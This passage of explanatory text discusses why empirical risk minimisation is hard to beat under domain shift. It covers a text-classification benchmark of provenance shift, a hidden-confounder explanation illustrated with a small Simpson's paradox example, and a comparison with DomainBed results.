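*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent benchmark of 19 methods for classifying text, including mixup and LISA. It studies "provenance shift", in which the sources stay the same but the frequency of a label within each source changes. For example, a clinic may supply training notes chosen because they mention drug abuse, and later send all its notes. A classifier that has learned to recognise the clinic's style will then predict drug abuse too often.

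The toolkit controls the strength of this association by sampling, and measures it as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the label's frequencies in two sources. If the label applies to 60% of notes from one clinic and 20% from another, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is about 1.1. If the frequencies are equal, the logarithm is zero. Tan and colleagues can therefore train a classifier at one value and test it at values increasingly far from it.

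They found that ERM fails under such shifts, and that removing the association between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. This agrees with the resampling explanation, because LISA's pairing rules also remove that association in the cow example. Drawing the same number of notes from each clinic doesn't necessarily remove it, since the label could still apply to 60% of one clinic's notes and 20% of the other's.

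### Hidden causes and the strength of ERM

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer a general explanation of why ERM is hard to beat on new domains. Many rival methods are designed to learn a relationship between inputs and labels that stays the same in every domain. Reddy and colleagues argue that real data often have a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the inputs and the label. When the confounder's distribution changes between domains, the relationship between the recorded variables can change too. A method restricted to constant relationships may then discard useful information that ERM keeps.

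They illustrate the problem with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when one pools the groups. In a smaller, invented version, the outcome is $Y = X - 2U$, where $U$ is hidden. In domain A, $U = 0$, and the data points $(X, Y)$ are $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$. In domain B, $U = 4$, and the points are $(3, -5)$ and $(5, -3)$. Within each domain, $Y$ rises by 1 when $X$ rises by 1, but a line fitted to all four points has a slope of −0.6.

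Blending doesn't recover the right slope. Carratino and colleagues proved that ordinary mixup leaves a least-squares line unchanged, and blending only points from different domains at $\alpha = 1$ gives a slope of −0.33. The fit lacks information about which domain each point belongs to. The average of $X$ is 0 in domain A and 4 in domain B, and the formula "$X$ minus twice the domain's average" predicts all four points exactly. In their own example, Reddy and colleagues found that domain summaries like these averages recovered the right direction, and that adding a recorded variable related to the hidden one improved predictions further.

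ERM also gets the slope wrong in this example when given only $X$, as do IRM and GroupDRO in their own examples. Hidden confounding therefore better explains why the specialised methods have no advantage over ERM than why ERM does well. Reddy and colleagues support their account mainly with tables of social and economic data, which often omit important causes.

The account fits DomainBed less well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in the coloured digits, a change of domain alters the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. For example, a drawing of a dog is still labelled as a dog. They attribute ERM's strong results to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning. Both explanations could be right for different data. One could test them by adding summaries of each domain to an ERM network on DomainBed. A clear gain would suggest that hidden differences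 between the domains matter for pictures as well.
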